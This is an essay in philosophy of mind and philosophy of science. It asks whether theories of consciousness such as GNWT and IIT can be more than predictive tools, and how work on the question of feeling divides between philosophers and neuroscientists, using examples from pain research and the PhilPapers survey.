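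The philosopher Kyle Stanford thinks the most serious rivals to a scientific theory are the ones nobody has thought of yet. When physicists accepted Aristotle's mechanics, their evidence also supported the later theories of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet conceived. The same was true of the theories that later replaced Newton's. Stanford argues that this has happened repeatedly in almost every science, so our evidence today probably also supports theories that nobody has thought of.

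Psillos replies that the history of science also contains a lot of continuity, and that scientists can learn from past mistakes and look harder for alternatives. This is a reasonable defense of chemistry, but it is less reassuring about consciousness. No current theory of consciousness has a record like Newton's, so it would be surprising if researchers had thought of every serious possibility.

### Why realists are not persuaded

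Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that theories that fit the same observations now may not do so later, because new instruments let scientists observe more and new background knowledge lets them draw new predictions from old theories. Critics reply that a theory could always have some rival that fits the same observations, even if the rival is different each decade.

Laudan and Leplin also denied that two theories with the same predictions must be equally well supported by the evidence. If coffee cures colds, a cold should clear up after several days of drinking coffee. But a cold that does so is hardly evidence that coffee cures colds, because colds clear up anyway. Evidence can also support a theory indirectly. They say that Brownian motion supported atomic theory by supporting statistical mechanics, a broader program to which atomic theory belonged, even though atomic theory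 alone didn't predict it. Samir Okasha has objected that they rely on principles of evidence that contradict each other.

Physicalists and naturalistic dualists make the same predictions about brain recordings. If indirect support is possible, physicalists could argue that physical explanations have worked for everything else. Chalmers would reply, as he did about vitalism, that those explanations accounted only for functions.

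Realists also choose between theories by other qualities, such as simplicity, explanatory power and fit with the rest of science. Van Fraassen thinks such qualities make a theory more useful but not more likely to be true. Tulodziecki argues that even if they did point to the truth, they wouldn't settle most serious disputes, because serious rivals all have some of them. Even an absurd theory, such as that fairies cause everything, can be simple and unify a great deal. In the dispute over whether continents move, supporters of the idea could explain why similar fossils turned up on different continents and why old rocks had the magnetism they did. Opponents answered that nobody knew how a continent could move, and that the idea conflicted with several other geological theories. Geologists had no formula for weighing these points.

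Tulodziecki concludes that such qualities can sometimes break a tie, but only case by case. They don't obviously do so between GNWT and IIT, because GNWT fits better with what psychologists know about attention and memory, while IIT has a mathematical definition that applies to any physical system.

### Standing well back from the uranium

The best-known argument for realism is that it would be a miracle if our most successful theories predicted so much so accurately without being at least roughly true. Psillos discusses an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose nothing has ever happened when people put two particular rocks together. On that evidence alone, an explosion next time is very unlikely. But if the rocks are uranium-235, atomic theory predicts that slamming them together fast enough to form a critical mass will cause an explosion. An explosion is therefore much more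 likely given both the past observations and atomic theory. It would be odd to rely on that prediction to stay safe while saying that atoms are only a convenient fiction.

Van Fraassen would stand back too, because he believes what the theory says about explosions. He thinks its success is no miracle, since scientists drop theories that fail, much as natural selection removes animals that can't escape predators. This explains why the surviving theories fit what scientists have already checked, but it explains less well why a theory should be right about something entirely new. Still, Newton's laws led astronomers to Neptune without being exactly true, so success is at best a sign that part of a theory is roughly right.

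Psillos thinks that people who deny that atoms exist face a further problem, because they also admit that scientists can't do without atoms in their theories. If physicists need atoms to make correct predictions, then their reasons for using the theory look like reasons to believe it. In 1951, the logician William Craig seemed to solve this problem by showing how to replace a theory with one that has all the same observable consequences and mentions only observable things. But the replacement needs infinitely many axioms, and Nelson Goodman objected that it would no longer unify our knowledge. It would be useless to a physicist who, like Mach, wanted economy of thought.

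Van Fraassen doesn't face this problem, because he doesn't deny that atoms exist. Neither does Stanford, who wrote in 2015 that "atoms exist" is probably true. He expects science to keep changing as profoundly as it has in the past, but he leaves it to scientists to discover which parts of their theories will last. Psillos says this "wait-and-see" instrumentalism is hardly different from a very cautious realism.

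### How far could brain recordings support a theory of feeling?

A more recent argument against realism, from Boge, in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, starts from a simple fact about probability. A theory can't be more probable than any claim it entails:

P(theory | evidence) ≤ P(claim | evidence)

If the evidence never makes one of a theory's claims more probable, it can't make the whole theory more probable than that claim was at the start, however many of the theory's predictions succeed. Boge thinks this often happens, because the evidence usually supports some rival theory that doesn't include the claim. Boge's examples include Maxwell's equations, but the argument also seems to apply to theories of consciousness.

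We can divide GNWT into the claim that the brain broadcasts whatever people are conscious of and the claim that being broadcast is all there is to being felt. Suppose the two claims are independent, and we give the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.3. The whole theory then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. If experiments make us certain of the first claim, the theory's probability rises to 0.3. More brain recordings won't raise it further, because a dualist who thinks that broadcasting causes feeling would expect the same recordings.

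Realists can reply that we should believe only the parts of a theory that survive when a better theory replaces it. Boge argues that they would then be using survival as evidence, which is controversial. But even without that reply, we can be confident that the brain broadcasts information and still be undecided about whether broadcasting is all there is to feeling.

### Yang's case for pragmatism

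Yang (2026) argues in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* that researchers should set aside the question of what consciousness is. Supporters of both GNWT and IIT could see the Cogitate results as partly vindicating their own theory, and Yang blames this on theories that are about what brain states are instead of what they do. Newton described how gravity works without speculating about its cause, and biologists studied genes long before anyone knew what they were made of. Yang wants to study consciousness the same way, by asking what a model of it lets us explain, predict and build.

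In Yang's model, the brain represents what we see and do in a continuous form, but it uses separate symbols for language and planning. Someone who has seen predators run at 10 and 20 kilometers an hour can smoothly estimate how one would move at 15. To talk or reason about predators, though, it helps to have one symbol that covers all of them. Conscious access is the translation from the first form to the second:

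T: N(x) → s

Here N(x) is a neighborhood of similar sensory states, and s is the single symbol that T assigns to all of them. For example, T might map many slightly different views of dogs to the symbol "dog".

Yang predicts that when people report seeing a dog, the brain activity for different dogs will become more alike as information moves from sensory areas to areas that handle symbols. Activity for dogs should stay distinct from activity for cats. When people are shown the same picture but don't report seeing it, the activity should converge less or not at all. Yang also predicts that broadcasting information won't make it available for report unless the brain has first turned it into a symbol. If confirmed, this would count against global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT).

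These predictions are useful, but pragmatism won't necessarily prevent disputes like those that followed Cogitate, since GNWT and IIT also made predictions about what the brain does. If Yang's predicted change appears only when people report a picture, a critic could argue that it comes from preparing to say "dog" rather than from seeing one.

Yang also treats the model as more than a tool, naming parts of the brain that might handle the symbols and presenting these as hypotheses that experiments could disprove. The model is pragmatic mainly because it leaves feeling out. Yang acknowledges that it is about access and doesn't solve the hard problem.

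This makes the comparison with genes less helpful because, as Chalmers pointed out, a gene is defined by what it does. Yang's model may one day explain how someone with a burn can tell us about it, but not why the burn hurts.

### Is a pain like a center of gravity?

The center of gravity of a ring is in the hole, where there is no metal. Engineers still use centers of gravity, for example to predict when a loaded truck will tip over. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centers of gravity. He thinks centers of gravity are real because they are "good abstract objects". He contrasts them with the center of the smallest sphere that would contain all the socks he has ever lost. That point is just as well defined, but nobody has any reason to care where it is.

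Wallace explains that Dennett wanted to avoid choosing between saying that beliefs are particular bits of brain tissue and saying that beliefs don't exist. Dennett identifies beliefs with patterns in what people are disposed to do. If you think it is about to rain, you may close the windows, bring in the laundry and look for an umbrella, and that one belief sums up all these actions. According to McAllister, Dennett holds that a real pattern must help us predict new cases and let us describe what we have seen more briefly.

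Dennett's position is therefore milder than calling beliefs useful fictions, since the patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. But *Instrumental Intentionality* (2022) argues that his official theory conflicts with how he uses its main concepts.

Even if Dennett is right about beliefs, it doesn't follow that pains are the same. The center of gravity of a set of objects on a line is

X = (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

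where each m is an object's mass and each x is its position. If a child of 30 kilograms sits at one end of a weightless 5-meter plank and a child of 20 kilograms sits at the other, their center of gravity is 2 meters from the heavier child. Nobody who knew the masses and positions, and understood the phrase "center of gravity", could still wonder where it was. With pain, Levine's question about why it hurts still seems open. Dennett would deny that there is anything more to ask. He may be right, but the comparison with centers of gravity doesn't show it.

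### Nobody infers their own burn

Physicists inferred that electrons exist because electrons would explain things they could observe. But someone who burns their hand on a stove doesn't infer that the burn hurts in order to explain why they are swearing. So an argument for doubting theoretical claims about unobservable things isn't a reason for them to doubt their own pain.

In *The Analysis of Sensations* (1886), Ernst Mach treated colors, sounds, warmth and pressure as the basic elements of all our knowledge, and included a drawing of what he saw with his right eye closed, with the side of his nose and part of his mustache in view. He thought a scientific theory was a convenient summary of how such sensations are related. His view that theories are only tools is therefore a strange reason to remove sensations from science.

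Theories of feeling are still hard to test. Ben has to infer Ann's pain, just as a neuroscientist always has to infer what people in the scanner feel. Illusionists such as Frankish would add that Ann may be wrong to think the burn has a quality of hurting. But they base this on a theory about introspection, which we would have no need to believe if all theories were mere tools.

### Why single out feeling?

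The argument about rival theories applies to every theory about unobservable things. If it shows that theories of consciousness are only tools, then theories of electrons and viruses are only tools too. People don't generally conclude from this that physicists should leave the study of electrons to philosophers.

Physicists agree about how to detect electrons, while researchers have no such agreement about consciousness. That is a good reason not to put much trust in current theories of consciousness, but it doesn't show that science can only ever provide tools. The problem is with the evidence for particular theories, and it would be less serious if researchers found better rules for detecting consciousness.

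The tool view even weakens one of the main complaints against cognitive science, that it can't explain why pain hurts. If theories are only for prediction and control, a theory that achieved both for pain would have done all that any theory can do. Anyone who still wanted an explanation would be expecting more from neuroscience than we can expect from physics under the tool view. Someone who holds the tool view and also makes this complaint would have to say why a tool for prediction and control should have to explain anything.

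### The patient who can't answer

Suppose that, according to one theory, a pain is felt only if the brain makes it available for report, while according to another, an earlier stage of brain activity is enough. In healthy people the two stages always occur together, so both theories correctly predict everything they say about their pain. Now suppose a brain injury leaves a patient with only the earlier stage and unable to speak or signal. The first theory implies that the patient feels nothing, and the second that the patient may be in agony.

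An instrumentalist can use either theory to predict that the patient will say nothing. The doctor wants to know whether to give morphine, which is risky to give just in case because it can slow breathing. To weigh that risk, the doctor has to consider how likely the second theory is to be true.

Some patients recover and can tell us what they felt. Their reports would be valuable, but a patient who remembers no pain may have felt it and forgotten, and fish can't give us any reports. Browning and Veit's advice to protect animals that may be conscious depends on the same kind of judgment, since taking care to prevent suffering only makes sense if the animals might really suffer.

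A constructive empiricist might say that the patient's pain is observable because the patient would observe it. Van Fraassen counts something as observable if people could observe it in the right circumstances, even if nobody does. He had in mind things like the moons of Jupiter, so counting pains stretches his view. But if we do count them, a theory of consciousness is empirically adequate only if it is right about what every patient feels, which is most of what a realist would ask of it.

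### Using a theory without believing all of it

Doctors don't have to believe IIT to use the magnetic pulse test it inspired on patients who can't communicate. They can trust the test because it distinguishes waking from dreamless sleep. Yang's model could be useful in the same way, as a guide to when people can report what they see.

Realists have no reason to object to treating theories of consciousness as tools for now. They think we should believe mature theories with a long record of success, and no theory of consciousness has predicted anything as surprising as the uranium explosion. So they can be as agnostic as van Fraassen about whether feeling is integrated information or broadcasting. They would change their minds if one of these theories began to make successful predictions that its rivals couldn't match, whereas van Fraassen would still see no need to believe its claims about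 the unobservable.

Stanford's caution also seems right for a field this young. Researchers can build experiments around GNWT or IIT while expecting that a theory nobody has thought of will eventually replace both.

The view that such theories could never be more than tools is much harder to defend. When the magnetic pulse produces a reaction between those typical of sleep and waking, the doctor still has to decide about the morphine, and a record of what healthy people said in the laboratory won't be enough to base that decision on.

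## Which parts of the question fall to philosophers and which to scientists?

A neuroscientist could tell a doctor which stages of an unresponsive patient's reaction to injury still work, but it isn't obvious who could say whether those stages are enough for the patient to feel pain. Philosophers and scientists have proposed very different ways to divide such questions between their fields.

### Functions for scientists, feeling for philosophers

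The case against cognitive science leaves functions to scientists and feeling to philosophers. Kriegel, in *What is the Philosophy of Consciousness?*, makes a good case for a similar division, with an argument close to Chalmers's about genes. Anything that stores information has a memory, even a 1970s desktop computer, but if a silicon system did everything consciousness does for us, we could still sensibly ask whether it felt anything. Kriegel concludes that psychologists and neuroscientists could finish their work without settling whether a pain is anything over and above what it does or the brain activity that goes with it.

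Kriegel's standard gives philosophers much less than the whole subject of feeling. By that standard, particle physicists can't settle how voting patterns relate to particles, and the claim that water is nothing but H2O is also philosophical. Yet chemists do nearly all the work on water, and the philosophical question that remains is so easy that hardly anyone notices it.

The remaining question about pain is hard, but scientists can still discover plenty about feelings. For example, they have found that burns hurt in two waves and which colors look alike.

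### Concepts for philosophers, facts for scientists

We could also divide the work by method. In 2003 the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued that neuroscientists often write nonsense when they say that the brain believes, decides or interprets things. Only a whole person or animal can do these things, they said, much as an airplane flies but its engines don't. If "the brain believes" makes no sense, no experiment can show that it is true. On this view, philosophers should check that a question makes sense before scientists look for the answer.

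*Philosophical Puzzles Evade Empirical Evidence* (Sarıhan, 2017) defends a similar split, using the question of whether we see the world directly or see only images that our brains construct. Some scientists think vision research has shown that we see only images, since the brain can produce the experience of a sunset when there is no sunset. Sarıhan replies that people have always known about dreams, so if this argument worked, nobody would have needed neuroscience to make it. And it doesn't work, because the disagreement is about what counts as seeing, and we can say that a dreamer sees nothing and only seems to see a sunset.

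Sarıhan treats a question as philosophical only if evidence can't settle it. This definition guarantees that evidence never settles a philosophical question, but it doesn't help us recognize one in advance. Philosophers once held that we see by sending out beams from our eyes, and Sarıhan lists this among the questions that have arguably passed to science.

Evidence can also change concepts, as thermometers changed the concept of temperature. In a related objection to Bennett and Hacker, Dennett argued that neuroscientists can usefully extend words like "decides" to parts of the brain.

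In *How to Separate Conceptual Issues from Empirical Ones*, Velmans (2007) divides problems more finely, into those that need new experiments, those that need new theories, and those that need us to re-examine assumptions we made before we had any theory. Velmans thinks the questions of what consciousness is and what it does need all three. If so, philosophers and scientists can divide up the tasks, but neither question belongs to just one of the two groups.

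### No border at all

Quine would have rejected a split between concepts and facts, because he denied that a sharp line separates statements that are true because of what words mean from those that are true because of how the world is. He thought philosophy was continuous with science. Patricia Churchland, the philosopher who wrote *Neurophilosophy* (1986), likewise expects neuroscience to change the questions philosophers ask.

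One of Churchland's examples is fire. People once counted burning wood, the sun and lightning as the same kind of thing. Scientists later found that wood burns by combining with oxygen, the sun shines because of nuclear fusion, and lightning is an electrical discharge. Nobody could have discovered this by analyzing the word "fire". "Consciousness" may also turn out to cover several different things. She adds that if we can't imagine how brain activity could be a pain, this may only show how little we know about the brain.

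Figdor (2026), in *The 21st Century Mind-Body Problem*, argues that biologists are already changing the question. The traditional problem was how a human mind relates to a human body. Figdor thinks research comparing species is turning it into the problem of how to organize many kinds of minds in a structure that reflects their evolutionary history.

Removing the border between philosophy and science lets philosophers and scientists both work on the question of feeling, but doesn't make it easier to answer. Sarıhan's main objection to neurophilosophy is that even a perfect map of which brain activity goes with which feeling wouldn't show that the two are identical. Followers of Quine can reply that we accept identities, such as that of water with H2O, because they make our theories simpler and explain more. This reply works only if simplicity is a reason to think a theory is true, which Kriegel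 and van Fraassen doubt.

### Adding experience to the data

Other people want philosophers and scientists to work on a joint science that counts experience itself as evidence. Negro, Corcoran and colleagues note in *The Philosophy of Science of Consciousness Science* that some researchers want to infer feelings from reports and behavior, much as physicists inferred electrons from where cathode rays hit a plate. Others think a science of feeling should start from experience, because people don't have to infer their own feelings.

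In 1996 the biologist Francisco Varela proposed a method called neurophenomenology. People would learn to describe their experiences carefully, and their descriptions would guide the analysis of their brain activity. They could then re-examine their experiences in light of the results.

Varela, Antoine Lutz and others published an experiment of this kind in 2002. People looked at a pattern in which a three-dimensional shape appeared, and after each trial they described how ready they had been for it. Experimenters usually treat differences in readiness as noise and average them out. When Lutz and colleagues instead grouped the trials by these descriptions, they found different patterns of synchrony at the front of the head before the shape appeared. How ready people said they had been was also correlated with how well they performed.

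Nobody could have sorted the trials this way without asking people about their experience. But the experimenters still worked from reports, which Dennett's method also allows. Training people to observe themselves can also lead them to find what they were taught to expect. According to Kriegel, early psychologists lost faith in introspection because they couldn't settle their disagreements and their theories seemed to influence what they observed. Edward Titchener, one of these psychologists, estimated that consciousness has about 42,415 basic elements.

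Chalmers also wants to use both kinds of data, and hopes they will lead to psychophysical laws, which would connect physical processes with experience. He proposes, for example, that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same experiences. He argues for this law with a thought experiment, roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a surgeon builds a silicon copy of the part of your brain that processes color. Each chip does exactly what one of your neurons does, and a switch lets you use either the neurons or the chips.
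2. Suppose the law is false, and tomatoes look red to you with the neurons but blue with the chips.
3. If you flip the switch back and forth, the tomato in front of you will keep changing from red to blue.
4. But you won't say or do anything about it, because the chips affect the rest of your brain just as the neurons did.
5. It is very hard to believe that you could fail to notice such a change, so the law is probably true.

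The argument makes the law plausible, but the experiment couldn't confirm it, since you would say the same things whether or not the color changed. Even if we knew every such law, we would know which feelings go with which physical processes but not why. Chalmers accepts this because he regards the laws as fundamental.

### Is the answer beyond us?

McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, doubts that either profession will find the answer. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it can't form a concept of that property. Monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons exist anyway. McGinn thinks we are in the same position with whatever explains how brains produce consciousness:

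1. Some natural property of the brain must explain consciousness, because otherwise consciousness would be a miracle.
2. We can't find this property by introspection, which shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain.
3. We can't find it by looking at the brain, because our senses show us things in space, and no spatial property could make the link intelligible.
4. We can't infer it from what we see in the brain. We need only physical concepts to explain physical observations, so we would never have a reason to introduce the right one.
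5. So we can't form a concept of this property at all.

McGinn thinks that a mind able to grasp the property that explains how brains produce consciousness would find the process no stranger than livers producing bile. He finds this reassuring because it means nothing about consciousness is miraculous. In his view, that removes the philosophical problem but leaves a scientific one that we can't solve.

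The fourth step is the weakest. Besides explaining brain recordings, researchers can ask why particular recordings go with particular experiences, and might introduce a new concept to explain that. McGinn's argument also relies heavily on intuition. He invites readers to imagine something visible in the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* ("Cognitive closure remains open"), overstates this problem by objecting that McGinn offers an intuition instead of an argument.

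Vlerick and Boudry argue in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that we may be able to find an answer even if we can't make intuitive sense of it. Physicists use quantum theory to make extremely accurate predictions, although nobody finds it easy to picture what the theory describes. We might likewise find the right theory of pain, test it and still feel baffled by it.

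### What do philosophers have instead?

Scientists could reasonably ask what philosophers would do with the question if it were left to them. Philosophers have no account that explains pain the way chemistry explains boiling. They have general views about how feeling relates to the physical world, and Kriegel's map of these views has ten main positions.

| View | What the pain of a burn is | Why an anesthetic stops it |
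|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic dualism | Something nonphysical that laws of nature tie to brain activity | The drug stops the activity that causes the pain |
| Identity theory | The brain activity itself | The drug stops the activity, so it stops the pain |
| Russellian monism | Part of the inner nature of the brain activity, which physics describes only from the outside | The drug changes the activity, and so changes what has this inner nature |

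Russellian monism builds on Bertrand Russell's point that physics describes how matter behaves but not what it is in itself. Strawson's panpsychism is one version of this view. Other Russellian monists hold that the basic ingredients of matter are neither mental nor physical, but nobody can say much about these ingredients or how they combine to produce a feeling such as a toothache.

All three views lead us to expect the same brain activity and the same reports of pain, so philosophers have their own problem of underdetermination.

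If scientists should give up the question because rival theories can fit the same results, philosophers have even less claim to it. Neuroscientists at least sometimes find that a prediction has failed, as supporters of both theories tested in Cogitate did.

Some philosophical views make testable predictions. If a nonphysical mind moves the body by acting on neurons, neurons should sometimes fire without a sufficient physical cause, but nobody has observed this. Philosophers can also discover that a view has consequences they can't accept. Jackson gave up his argument about Mary without any new experiment, because he came to think that feelings with no effects couldn't explain her amazement.

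### What do philosophers believe?

PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the answers of 1,785 philosophers to the 2020 PhilPapers survey. 51.9 percent accepted or leaned toward physicalism about the mind, and 32.1 percent toward non-physicalism. Of the 998 who answered whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, 62.4 percent said yes and 29.8 percent said no. So a fair number of physicalists probably think there is a hard problem.

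No single theory of consciousness had the support of much more than a third:

| Theory of consciousness | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|
| Functionalism, on which a state is conscious because of what it does | 33.0% |
| Dualism | 22.0% |
| Identity theory | 13.3% |
| Panpsychism | 7.5% |
| Eliminativism, which denies that consciousness exists | 4.5% |

These figures may not represent the whole profession, because only 23 percent of the philosophers invited completed the survey. Many also chose to answer extra questions, including the one about the hard problem. Among those who were assigned that question, 56 percent said yes, 23 percent said no, and the rest skipped it or gave another answer.

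Most respondents disagree with at least one step in the case against cognitive science. Seventy-two percent favored scientific realism and 15 percent opposed it, so few philosophers would accept that theories are merely tools.

Philosophers seem to change their minds slowly. Among those who took part in both the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys, support for most views shifted by less than two percentage points. Leaving the question to philosophers alone probably wouldn't produce agreement soon.

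### How a distinction changed experiments

Each field has nevertheless changed the other. Block's distinction between feeling and access gave researchers reason to worry that when people said they saw something, some of the recorded brain activity came from noticing it, remembering it or preparing to report it.

Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory once treated an electrical brain wave called the P3b as a sign that information had become conscious. It begins about a third of a second after a stimulus and is much larger when people report seeing the stimulus. Michael Pitts and colleagues tested this idea by having people watch for a change in some small disks while lines elsewhere on the screen sometimes formed a square. Many people didn't notice the squares at first. After the experimenters asked about them, people noticed the squares while still watching the disks. The squares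 produced a P3b only in a final round, when people had to look for them, so people could apparently see a square without a P3b.

The same concern led to experiments in which people don't report what they see, and it is one reason Cogitate included pictures that had nothing to do with the task.

The people who noticed the squares could have reported them, so they had access to them by Block's definition. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that feeling and access are different things. Negro and colleagues note that some researchers think science can't study feeling apart from access at all. But even researchers who reject Block's distinction can use an experiment that separates seeing a square from having to do something about it.

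### Patients who don't mind pain

Medicine also influences philosophy. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with brain damage who said that a pinprick hurt but smiled and held out her hand for more. They called her condition asymbolia for pain. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six more patients, who had damage to the insula, a part of the cortex hidden in a deep fold. These patients could recognize pain, but they didn't pull away from it or seem upset by it.

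Some patients say they are in pain but don't seem bothered by it. Their reports are hard to reconcile with several accounts of pain. Functionalists often describe pain as a state that injury causes and that makes people pull away and want it to stop, and the official medical definition describes pain as unpleasant.

The philosopher Nikola Grahek argued in 2001 that pain has separable parts, and that people with asymbolia have the sensation without the unpleasantness. Philosophers then had to explain both parts. Colin Klein, for example, thinks that a pain is a command to protect part of the body, such as by keeping weight off an ankle. A pain that people don't mind looks like a counterexample, since it doesn't move them to protect anything. Klein replied in 2015 that these patients have stopped caring about their bodies, so they may still receive the command but have no reason to obey it.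 He noted as evidence that they also fail to react to threats. Other philosophers think the patients no longer perceive the injury as bad for them.

There are few such patients, and the evidence depends on what people with brain damage mean when they say something hurts. Insula damage can't be the whole explanation, because a man who had lost nearly all of his insula on both sides still found pain unpleasant.

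In 1997, Pierre Rainville and colleagues used hypnotic suggestion to change how unpleasant healthy people found hot water without much changing how intense it felt. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a part of the brain, changed along with the unpleasantness.

If pain has these two parts, we may need two explanations of why a burn hurts. Pain may be unpleasant partly because we want it to stop, and a want is easier to describe by its function than a sensation is. Cognitive scientists might then explain much of what is bad about pain even if they couldn't explain the sensation itself.

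### Working out what a test shows

Kriegel thinks philosophers can also help by listing the kinds of experience that need explaining. Harnad and Economos, for example, couldn't agree on whether wondering about next Thursday's weather feels like anything. Thoughts may never be felt, the feeling may be a mixture of mental images and emotions, or thinking may have a feeling of its own. If it does, a theory of consciousness should account for that feeling. Kriegel gives the job of listing experiences to philosophers mainly because few people in science departments do it, so scientists could easily join in.

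Negro and colleagues, who come from both philosophy and neuroscience, suggest that philosophers of science can help researchers work out what an experiment tests. For example, in 2003 Dehaene and colleagues published a computer model of the global workspace that simulated details such as the flow of sodium and potassium in neurons. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) doesn't depend on those details. A slightly different model might predict a different sign that information has entered the workspace, so a failed prediction might refute only the model rather than the theory.

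A successful prediction can also be weak evidence for a theory. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Negro has argued that some of the predictions in Cogitate didn't severely test the two theories, because they would probably have succeeded even if both were false.

Corcoran and colleagues want theorists to state how likely they think each result is before an experiment. Suppose a burst of brain activity could be short, medium or long. One theorist gives these results probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while a more cautious rival gives each a third. Bayes's theorem tells us how to update our opinion of the two theories:

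new odds = old odds × P(result | first theory) / P(result | second theory)

If the burst is short, the odds shift toward the first theory by a factor of 0.8 ÷ 0.333, or 2.4. If it is medium or long, they shift toward the second by a factor of about 3.3. The first theorist's specific prediction can therefore gain the theory some support, but at the risk of losing more.

Negro and colleagues point out that this method can't show whether the winning theory is about consciousness or about something else, such as attention. The doctor has a similar problem. A theory might perfectly predict when patients will say they are in pain, but someone would still have to argue that it applies to a patient who can't communicate.
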